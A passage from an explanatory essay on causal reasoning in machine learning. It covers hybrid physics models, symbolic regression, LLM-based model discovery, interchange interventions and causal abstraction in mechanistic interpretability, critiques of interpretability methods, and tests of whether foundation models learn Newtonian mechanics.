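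The exact figure depends on the SCM's equations, which the data do not determine. Bjøru and colleagues therefore also calculated the range over all equations that fit the data and the graph, which was narrow in this case (0.121 to 0.138). Reporting such a range is an alternative to Hwang and colleagues' approach. It lets the classifier keep using every concept and shows how much the missing knowledge affects the result.

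Among 1,505 people without grey hair whom the classifier had labelled young, turning the hair grey flipped the label for 32 per cent. The figure was 58 per cent for men and 18 per cent for women, a difference an auditor would want to investigate. Adding glasses almost never flipped the label.

Bjøru and colleagues compared their scores with those from TCAV, an older method that finds the direction inside a network that corresponds to a concept, then measures the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the output. For women whom another classifier had labelled unattractive, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995. The probability of sufficiency, calculated for young women only, was 0.034. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that TCAV picked up concepts correlated with arched eyebrows. Both scores could also be right, since a change may nearly always raise the output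 without raising it enough to change the label.

The weakest component is the image generator. It learned from photographs in which grey hair usually accompanies wrinkles, so it may add wrinkles when someone asks only for grey hair, and the wrinkles would then account for part of the 32 per cent. To discourage this, the researchers made age and hair colour separate concepts, and they checked the generated images by eye. They acknowledge that the images with grey hair were poorer, which could also have affected the classifier. Photographs of the same people before and after dyeing their hair would be a better test.

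The SCM is also open to question. Bjøru and colleagues had a language model choose the direction of many arrows, and the resulting graph has an arrow from gender to smiling, which they defend as shorthand for social expectations that the graph leaves out.

### Writing a known law into the model

In many sciences, researchers already know part of the mechanism. Suppose C is now the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood, and the body removes a constant fraction of it per hour:

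dC/dt = −kC

The solution is C(t) = C(0)·e^(−kt), and the half-life is 0.693/k. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.2 per hour cuts the half-life from 6.9 to 3.5 hours. After 12 hours, 30 per cent of the drug would remain at the lower rate and 9 per cent at the higher rate.

The law does not specify k for a particular patient. In a hybrid model, a neural network predicts k from her age, weight and laboratory results, and the model then uses the equation to calculate the concentration. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between the calculated and measured concentrations.

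The network can influence the prediction only through k, which a pharmacologist can compare with published values, even if the network itself is as opaque as any other. The answers to some what-if questions don't depend on the network. For example, if k stays the same, doubling the starting concentration doubles every later concentration, even if no patient in the data had such a large dose. Anandkumar (2026) argues more generally in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* that adding physical laws to AI models helps them extrapolate and gives researchers a way to verify what they find.

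A hybrid model can also learn a whole function instead of one number. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes Hamiltonian neural networks, which learn a function for a system's energy and derive its motion from Hamilton's equations of mechanics. Samuel Greydanus and colleagues introduced them in 2019 and tested them on systems such as springs and pendulums. In an ordinary network's predictions, the system's energy gradually drifted, while in the Hamiltonian network's it stayed nearly constant. The design guarantees only the property built into it, and it would not suit a pendulum with a lot of friction, which loses energy.

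Hybrid models can fail when two parameters trade off against each other. Suppose the liver removes the drug at rate k₁ and the kidneys at rate k₂:

dC/dt = −(k₁ + k₂)·C

Blood samples determine only the sum of the liver and kidney rates. If the sum is 0.2 per hour, the network could supply 0.15 for the liver and 0.05 for the kidneys, or the reverse, and predict the same concentrations. But if the patient's kidneys fail, the drug's half-life becomes 4.6 hours in the first case and 13.9 hours in the second, so a doctor who relied on the wrong pair could give her a dangerous dose. More blood samples would not separate the two rates, but measuring how much of the drug appears in her urine would.

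A network can also hide an error in the law. The body removes a roughly constant number of grams of alcohol per hour, not the constant fraction that the equation assumes. If someone used the equation for alcohol and gave the network the dose as an input, the network could compensate by predicting a smaller k for larger doses. The predicted concentrations might look reasonable, but a reader would wrongly conclude that people who drink more have livers that remove alcohol more slowly.

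### Searching for the law itself

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. The user supplies the variables and the permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication and powers. Some methods repeatedly alter and combine formulas and keep the best, while others choose a few terms from a fixed list. Most favour short formulas over long ones that fit only slightly better.

The result is an equation that a scientist can read, differentiate and compare with theory. According to the physicist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025), such equations tend to make better predictions outside the range of the training data, but finding them takes a lot of computing. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) points out that readable models let scientists check whether a prediction rests on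 a meaningful pattern or on an artefact of the data. Accuracy alone does not show this, since a network can predict planetary orbits without having learned the law of gravity.

A formula that fits well may still fail outside the range of the data. The speed of many enzyme reactions follows the Michaelis–Menten law,

r = k·E·A / (K + A)

where E is the amount of enzyme and A is the concentration of the substance it acts on. The speed rises with A at first, then levels off as the enzyme becomes fully occupied. With k·E = 1 and K = 1, the law becomes r = A/(1 + A). If a chemist only tries concentrations up to 0.1, the simpler formula r = A is never more than 10 per cent too high. At a concentration of 10, it is 11 times too high. The parameters also trade off in the low range, where doubling both k and K would change the speed by less than 5 per cent.

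In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) tested a system that searches for reaction laws like this one. A language model proposes formulas, and a statistical procedure fits and compares them. The system chooses its own experiments, in which it can set seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and the amount of enzyme. Murphy compared it with LLM-AutoSciLab, the method published with the benchmark. The table describes the formulas each had found after 15 experiments on three reactions. The numbers in brackets are errors in the logarithm of the speed, and an error above 0.05 counts as a failure.

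| True law | Murphy's system | LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
| Michaelis–Menten | Correct form (0.002) | Correct form (0.011) |
| Michaelis–Menten with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | Correct form, multiplied by three unnecessary factors (0.033) | Wrong form, a product of powers (0.750) |
| A power of the concentration, with no upper limit | Wrong form, which levels off (0.115) | Nearly correct form, with weak unnecessary terms (0.018) |

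The first result is the least surprising, because the Michaelis–Menten law is standard in biochemistry textbooks and will have appeared many times in a language model's training data. This may also explain why Murphy's system proposed a law for the third reaction in which the speed levels off, when it actually keeps rising.

The second reaction shows why a low error is not enough. Murphy's system passed, but its formula includes factors for acidity and two other substances that play no part in the true law. A chemist who read the formula as a mechanism might waste time investigating them. LLM-AutoSciLab's formula for the same reaction is a worse guide to interventions because it makes the speed proportional to E^0.065. It predicts that doubling the enzyme would raise the speed by only 5 per cent, when the speed should double.

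### AI systems that write models and choose experiments

Some scientific models are too complicated for a single formula. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write whole simulators, which can run to hundreds of lines of code. Its method, ModelSMC, improves a population of candidate simulators in rounds.

1. Give each candidate a weight according to how probable it makes the observed data, averaged over the plausible values of its parameters. A candidate that fits only after very fine tuning gets a low weight.
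2. When a few candidates have most of the weight, copy them and drop the weakest.
3. Have the language model revise some of the survivors, using its earlier attempts and an assessment of how they performed.

Wahl and colleagues report that this produced accurate and interpretable models of real data from neuroscience and pharmacology. They also prove that, as the population grows, the weights approach the correct probabilities for the candidate models given the data. The proof assumes that the language model could propose any plausible simulator and that the computer calculates the weights exactly, though in practice it has to estimate them. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Wahl and two of his co-authors, Daniel Gedon and Jakob Macke, discuss how to constrain, build and interpret such models.

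Even the correct probabilities can leave several mechanisms in contention, as with the liver and kidney rates that have the same sum.

Murphy's system deals with this by choosing its own interventions. It runs the experiment on which its leading candidates' predictions differ most, then updates the candidates' weights. If even the best candidate predicts the result badly, the language model proposes new formulas, often by modifying old ones. Murphy reports that the system needed fewer experiments than the methods he compared it with. He also applied it to simulated blood glucose, with a limit of six experiments, and to a simulated nerve cell, with a limit of ten.

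He judges the models by their predictions for new experiments and does not require them to recover the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can respond to interventions in nearly the same way. This test is reasonable if a chemist wants to know how fast a reaction will run, but weaker if she wants to know which step a new drug would block, especially if none of the experiments interfered with that step.

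Another check is to compare a formula with existing theory. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* describes AI-Descartes, a system that does this with formulas it generates from data. A chemist can do something similar by hand. When substrate is plentiful, doubling the enzyme should roughly double the initial reaction rate, so she could reject the formula with E^0.065 without running another experiment.

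## Tracing causes inside a trained network

Most neural networks in use have neither a readable formula nor a causal graph. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study such a network after training and try to describe its internal computation as an algorithm people can follow.

### A causal system with every part exposed

A trained network, together with the inputs it normally receives, is an SCM. Its variables are the activations, the numbers that the network's units (neurons) produce while processing an input. The weights determine the equations, and the arrows run from each layer to later ones. A researcher can observe every activation, set any of them to any value, and rerun exactly the same case with one thing changed, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts networks in this respect with weather, brains and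 economies.

The variables inside a trained network are hard to interpret because they have no labels. In the glucose example, we knew from the start that C stood for carbohydrate, but a researcher may learn that raising the 412th activation in a network's seventh layer slightly lowers the output without learning what that activation represents. Concept-based models avoid this problem by defining what their variables represent before training, whereas in an ordinary network researchers have to work it out afterwards.

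### Moving a number from one run to another

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and never makes a mistake. It might compute a + b first and then add c, compute b + c first and then add a, or add all three at once. These methods give identical outputs, so checking more sums would not show which one the network uses.

An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis by moving part of the network's internal state from one run to another.

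1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, some part of it now holds 3, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the state of the same part, which should now stand for 9. The output is 15.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace that part's state with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts, 9 + 3 = 12.

A post on the Stanford AI Lab's blog introduces the method with a similar example. If the part had no influence, the output would still be 6. If it held only a, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. An output of 12 rules out both possibilities, but a part that held b + c would also give 1 + 11 = 12. Using (4, 5, 10) as the second input distinguishes a + b from b + c, because moving a + b still gives 12 while moving b + c gives 16.

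If the algorithm and the network agree for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts the effects of interventions on its own variables. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that intervening on the algorithm must have the same effect as making the corresponding intervention in the network.

### When no neuron holds the sum

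The part that holds a + b need not be a neuron. Consider a network with two neurons in its middle layer:

h₁ = a + b + 2c, h₂ = c, output = h₁ − h₂

For (1, 2, 3), h₁ is 9 and h₂ is 3. For (4, 5, 6), h₁ is 21 and h₂ is 6. Copying h₁ from the second run into the first gives an output of 21 − 3 = 18, and copying only h₂ gives 9 − 6 = 3. Neither is the predicted 12, so a researcher who tested one neuron at a time would reject the hypothesis. But h₁ − 2h₂ always equals a + b. If she changes h₁ to 15, this combination becomes 9 while c stays at 3, and the output is 15 − 3 = 12.

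Trained networks often store information in combinations of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. Researchers could not find sets of neurons that held those answers, but they found the answers after rotating the coordinates of a layer, which replaces its neurons with weighted sums of neurons.

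Distributed alignment search found the rotation by adjusting the weighted sums until swaps produced the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The search is efficient, but it trains the translation between network and algorithm to make the hypothesis succeed.

### Scoring the match

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A network can be right on every ordinary input and still score badly, as the two-neuron network does if a researcher treats h₁ as the sum.

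A high score is evidence that, for inputs like those tested, the chosen part does the job the algorithm gives it. The score is still an estimate: with 96 matches in 100 random swaps, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 90 to 98 per cent. The four failures might also follow a pattern, such as all involving negative numbers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats such scores statistically, randomly choosing both the inputs and which variables to swap. The score also needs a baseline, because on a yes-or-no task half the swaps may match by chance. Even a high score does not rule out that a different algorithm would score just as well.

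### Why a part's meaning depends on the whole system

Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue on philosophical grounds for explaining a system through its organised computation. Drawing on a long tradition in cognitive science, they argue that even if researchers could record and change every neuron in a brain at will, most of the work of explaining the mind would remain, because researchers would still have to identify which algorithm the neurons carry out.

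An explanation at that level has to cover the whole system, because what a part represents depends on what affects it and what it affects. Geiger and colleagues say that a part represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The state for a + b meets all three conditions. It varies with the sum, and the output depends on it. It can also misrepresent the sum. When a researcher moves the state for 9 into a run where a + b is 3, the output is too high by 6.

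The third condition creates a complication when the network gets an input wrong. An algorithm that includes that exception will match the network better than plain addition does. But if that algorithm is what the network is supposed to compute, the output is not a mistake. We can call the output an error only if we prefer plain addition, even though it fits the network slightly worse.

### Finding parts to intervene on

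In a large network, researchers first need candidate causes to test. They can look for these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. The autoencoders in the cell-biology study below rewrite 1,152 activations as 4,608 features, of which 32 are active at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at what activates it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that features that are easy to interpret may not be the only possible ones.

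Ablation means switching off part of a network, usually by setting it to zero, and measuring what changes. This tests whether the part is necessary for some behaviour, and switching off everything else tests whether it is sufficient. Ablation reveals less than an interchange intervention about what a part represents, because it tries only one value, which may never occur when the network runs normally.

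### Fragment length in an Alzheimer's detector

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported on a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood. The network, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights and converts each DNA fragment into a list of numbers. A classifier combines these lists into a prediction for each patient. Prima Mente trained the classifier on 81 people from an Oxford study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

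Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines a trained classifier in two ways. The researchers first trained probes, which are simple models that predict a property from a network's activations. The probes recovered both a fragment's length and its methylation, a chemical marking that helps control genes. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated the influence of each of its features using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

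Next, they built a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. They kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data. They then tested the classifier on 25 people from a different cohort, alongside versions that used other inputs.

| Inputs | Ranking score | 95% interval |
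|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three on its own, but the intervals overlap so much that 25 people cannot settle the matter.

The study supports the claims that Pleiades's last layer contains information about fragment length and that the disease classifier is sensitive to features correlated with length. However, gradients describe the effects of small changes, and a feature that correlates with length may also carry other information. A stronger test would replace a healthy person's values for the nine features with those of a patient with Alzheimer's and check whether the predicted diagnosis changed to Alzheimer's. The simple classifier can't substitute for this test, because two models can predict the same diagnosis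 in different ways.

The evidence about the disease is weaker. Fragment length predicted the diagnosis in a small sample, and Goodfire acknowledges that it may reflect either the disease or a confounder. For example, a clinic might have stored blood from patients and healthy volunteers differently. Goodfire's final classifier scored 0.51 on data about Parkinson's disease. This could be because the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but classifiers also fail on new data because laboratories work differently. Even if the signal is real, fragment length is probably like the glucose reading, a consequence of disease that helps with diagnosis but gives no target for treatment.

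### Features inside a model of the cell

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studies Geneformer, an 18-layer network trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. In earlier work he had traced the effects of 30 features, chosen because they had clear biological labels. Here he used 20 cells from a leukaemia cell line and switched off, one at a time, all 4,065 features that were active often enough in one layer, recording how the features in three later layers responded.

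He found 1,393,850 links in which switching off one feature consistently changed another by more than half a standard deviation. Seventy-two features had more than 1,000 links each. Of the 20 with the most links, eight (40 per cent) had no biological label, so the earlier selection method would have missed them. Among all the traced features, 46 per cent had no label, so a label is of little use in predicting how influential a feature is.

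Kendiukhov also switched off related features together, in eight groups of three. For features from the same biological pathway, removing all three had on average 59 per cent of the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only seven of 5,000 comparisons. He concludes that the features are redundant and that the network contains no logic gates that need several of them at once.

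This conclusion is doubtful, as a simple case with two features shows.

| How the output depends on A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Joint effect ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Output lost | Output lost | Output lost | ½ |
| Either is enough | No change | No change | Output lost | Greater than 1 |

Removing two features together has a smaller effect than the sum of removing each alone if a gate needs both, and a larger effect if the features back each other up. The features in each of Kendiukhov's groups also came from three successive depths of the network, so the first may act through the other two. In such a chain, removing one feature does as much damage as removing all three. Real features are rarely all-or-nothing, but the ratio of the joint effect to the sum cannot by itself establish redundancy.

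In a third experiment, he amplified 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells. All three in the last layer moved the network's output for immature cells towards the pattern of mature ones, while the four in a middle layer mostly moved it away. The shifts were tiny, about 0.001 to 0.003 on a measure built from similarity scores that range from −1 to 1. The last-layer result is unsurprising, because those features feed almost directly into the output and he had chosen them for their association with maturity. Amplifying randomly chosen features from the same layer would give a useful comparison.

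These are all causal effects inside Geneformer. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so the only statistical question is whether the links hold in cells beyond those tested. The labels also have some support. The companion study *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports that switching off a feature typically changed the output for its own genes 2.36 times as much as for other genes.

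But nobody altered a gene in a living cell to check these links, so they are not evidence about gene regulation. Another companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), used data from cells in which researchers had suppressed one of 100 genes, 48 of which make proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov tested whether the features that responded involved those proteins' known targets, and concluded that the features captured little regulatory logic. Geneformer seems to have learned which genes tend to be active together, and much less about which genes control which. A more direct test is to have a network predict the result of altering a gene, as some benchmarks do.

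### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had left out a correction for testing many places in the brain, to show how easily the usual methods could produce false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. In one experiment, researchers used probes to predict from each layer of the language model BERT whether a film review was positive. The probes did better than chance on every layer, but on no layer did they do significantly better than on 100 copies of BERT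 with random weights, so beating chance was not good evidence that BERT represents sentiment. Reviews contain words like "awful", and random layers preserve enough of that information for a probe to find it.

Interventions may be no safer than probes, which only read activations, if the translation between network and algorithm can be as complicated as the researcher likes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few conditions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that each layer retains all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it. Roughly, the translation can recover the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that produce that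 answer. The algorithm's steps then take place in the translation and need not occur in the network.

The proof assumes that the network can do the task, so it does not cover networks with random weights, but the experiments do. The task was to name the recipient in a sentence where one of two people gives something to the other. Language models with random weights could not do this, yet they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent when the translation was flexible. When translations were limited to weighted sums, only a fully trained model came close to a perfect score.

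### Several explanations that fit equally well

Limiting the translation to weighted sums does not always produce a single answer. Suppose the middle layer of an adding network copies a, b and c into three neurons, and the output adds all three in one step, so the network never computes a + b or b + c first. A researcher can still rewrite the activations as a + b, a − b and c. If she replaces the value of a + b in the run on (1, 2, 3) with 9 from another run and leaves the other two quantities alone, the neurons become 4, 5 and 3, and the output is 12. This works for every pair of inputs, so the hypothesis that the network computes a + b first scores 100 per cent. The hypothesis that it computes b + c first also scores 100 per cent if she uses different weighted sums.

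Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that each computed this function perfectly, and an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted perfectly. In their experiments on network size, no network had exactly one valid circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

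These are toy networks, and nobody can carry out the same count in a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that size alone does not remove the problem.

More interventions can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit a network's behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does keeping only B. The two explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favour either. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which an explanation that mentions only B gets wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation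 that mentions only A, which leaves the one that includes both neurons. Similarly, an experiment can distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs when observation cannot.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, for one family of systems, the high-level variables can be recovered if each has some low-level variables that influence only it and some that only it influences. The copying layer doesn't meet this condition, because a and b reach the output separately and no low-level variable belongs to a + b alone.

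### Statistical tests and the defenders' reply

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers repeat their whole analysis on networks with random weights. If B random networks are tested and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

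The choice of what to randomise determines what the test can show. In an experiment on place names, researchers kept a language model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer processes it, and randomised only the layers. This let them measure what the layers added. A probe could predict where a place was from the embeddings, which accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. If the researchers had compared the probe's results with guessing instead, they would have attributed to the layers information about location that was mostly present in the embeddings.

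They tried the test only on probes, and they describe it as a low bar because a network can pass if training changed something, even if the proposed explanation of that change is wrong. So they also want researchers to state which interventions an explanation is supposed to predict, report the uncertainty in its score, and list every explanation that fits.

A version of this objection dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that with a loose enough mapping, almost any physical object could count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply by restricting which translations are admissible, and they suggest judging explanations by how well they generalise and predict. One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports them. The translation had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that were not in its training data.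 If it had found a real step in the network, it should have worked for new names too.

Another defence is that, in practice, an engineer may not care which of two explanations is true if both predict the network's behaviour equally well and are equally useful for controlling it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this view sympathetically, but points out that anyone who says a network implements one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

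Testing on new inputs helps more with random networks than with ties between translations. In the copying layer, the translations for a + b and b + c are both exact for every input, including new ones. A defender could accept both, since both sums are facts about the same three numbers, but she could not conclude that the network adds one pair before the other. This doesn't matter for predicting the output after a swap, but it matters to an engineer who hopes to repair a faulty a + b step, because the network has no such step.

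Kendiukhov's map of Geneformer would be a good candidate for the random-network test. Tracing the 4,065 features took 17.7 hours on a laptop, so tracing 20 random versions would take about two weeks, plus the time to train new autoencoders. If a few dozen features also dominated those networks, the pattern would come from Geneformer's architecture or the autoencoders rather than from anything Geneformer had learned about cells.

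## Testing whether a predictor has learned the mechanism

Researchers can also test what a network has learned without looking inside it. If it has learned the mechanism behind its data, it should predict accurately under interventions and conditions that were absent from its training data.

The glucose predictor fails such a test. Suppose a patient eats 60 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast and a nurse then infuses glucose until her reading is 140. The predictor gives her a 94 per cent probability of diabetes, because most patients in the old records who ate that breakfast and had that reading had the disease. The correct figure is still 15 per cent. Testing the predictor on new records from the same clinic would not reveal the error, because none of those patients had an infusion.

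Some new conditions would not expose it either. If the clinic began serving everyone 100 grams, the predictor would still be correct, because breakfast and diabetes would affect the reading in the same way as before. One success under new conditions is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the mechanism.

### What robust decisions reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system can pass enough of these tests only if it has learned a causal model. They study agents, which are systems that make decisions to get a high average payoff. A classifier counts as an agent if we treat its label as the decision and its accuracy as the payoff. An agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls below the best possible.

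In the theorems, conditions change through local interventions, which alter a variable without regard to the values of the others. For example, a nurse could set every reading to 140, or a faulty meter could add 10 to each. Interventions can also be mixed, with one applying to some cases and another to the rest. The agent receives a description of the change but no new training.

If an agent makes the best decision under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that can influence the payoff, including the observations the agent acts on.

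Decisions can reveal the probabilities behind them. In a small example, a doctor gains 3 points for treating a patient who has diabetes, loses 1 point for treating one who does not, and scores zero for doing nothing. Treating gives a positive expected score if the probability of diabetes is above 25 per cent, so a doctor who knows only the base rate of 15 per cent treats nobody. If an intervention gives diabetes to a fraction q of patients and leaves the rest alone, the probability of diabetes becomes q + 0.15·(1 − q), which reaches 25 per cent at q ≈ 0.118. An observer who sees only that the doctor starts treating everyone at this value of q can calculate the base rate of 15 per cent.

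Decisions can also reveal causal arrows. After the glucose infusion, the doctor should treat nobody. In the contrived SCM in which glucose causes diabetes, she should treat everyone, because the infusion raises the probability of diabetes well above 25 per cent. Her decisions therefore distinguish two SCMs that patient records cannot. Richens and Everitt's proof also uses decisions, by finding the mixtures at which the best one changes.

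Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem covers agents whose regret is small under every local intervention. Their decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may leave out weak arrows. The errors in the model's probabilities are at most proportional to the regret. A third theorem gives the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

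The theorems assume that the best decision depends on the conditions. They also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, which holds for diagnosis but not for steering a car. They exclude finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. The most demanding requirement is that the agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model.

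Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the limit on worst-case regret with a limit on average regret. It also shows that an agent with only one-step goals does not need an accurate model. Finally, it shows that the model recovered from an agent's behaviour does not generally identify causal relations between parts of the environment at the same moment.

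None of these theorems covers a predictor tested only on familiar data. They require low regret under many sets of conditions, and high accuracy on new records from the same clinic limits regret under only one. Richens and Everitt point out that a classifier trained to cope with changes in conditions faces a hidden causal discovery problem, because it must learn whether the label causes the features or the reverse. Records from a single population are generally not enough to determine this.

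The theorems also leave open how an agent stores its causal model. They show only that someone could calculate the model from the agent's decisions, which could be true even if the agent is a network whose weights nobody can interpret.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a foundation model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's mechanics. A foundation model is a large network that learns from broad data and that people then adapt to particular tasks. Like Freeborn, they use the contrast between Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force, and they base their experiment on it.

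They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. The transformer had 109 million weights. On new solar systems, the mean squared error of its predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet would stay where it was. At 100 steps, it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

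In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on the current state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Someone who understands this will look for a rule based on the state when they have to predict an unfamiliar quantity from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests whether a network does the same.

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of a planet's position and velocity.
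2. Train the network a little further, on 100 examples of this quantity.
3. Do this for 100 different quantities, starting from the original network each time.
4. Take pairs of new orbits and measure how similar the retrained networks' predictions are for the two orbits in each pair.
5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

If the network generalises from the state, it should give similar predictions for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle does. Instead, it often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

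In a simpler experiment, a walker moves along a line of five positions, starting at the first, and a network learns to predict legal next moves. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position, so any quantity that depends only on position must be equal for both. One score measures how consistently the retrained networks give the same answer for sequences that end at the same position, and another measures how well they distinguish sequences that end at different positions. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although the next move it rated most likely was always legal.

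On the board game Othello, the networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same next moves. They had learned enough about the board for their training task. But the probe can understate what a network has learned. A transformer trained on games scored 0.62 for distinguishing boards, compared with 0.84 for one not trained on games. Yet the trained transformer was more accurate at a new task, judging which colour had more pieces, at 96 per cent compared with 75.

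Vafa and colleagues then tested gravity directly. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the orbit network further to predict this force, then applied symbolic regression to its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

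Symbolic regression will find some formula for almost any set of numbers, so I would not conclude that the network used five laws. The result is better evidence that it did not use the same law throughout.

The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair, because the oracle receives the masses. A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path around a much heavier sun, so an orbit does not reveal the planet's mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the extra training, which left only the distance to account for. When they also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, symbolic regression still gave an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

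Three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, mostly did badly on a small version of the force task. They had to fill in missing values without being told they were forces. Current models are much stronger, so this part of the study needs repeating.

### What made the forces appear

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure and found three design choices that mattered.

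Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which started out random, so neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned which bins were close. In the network's internal representation, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds, and without accurate positions the network could not calculate distances or forces. Using fewer bins helped, as did entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

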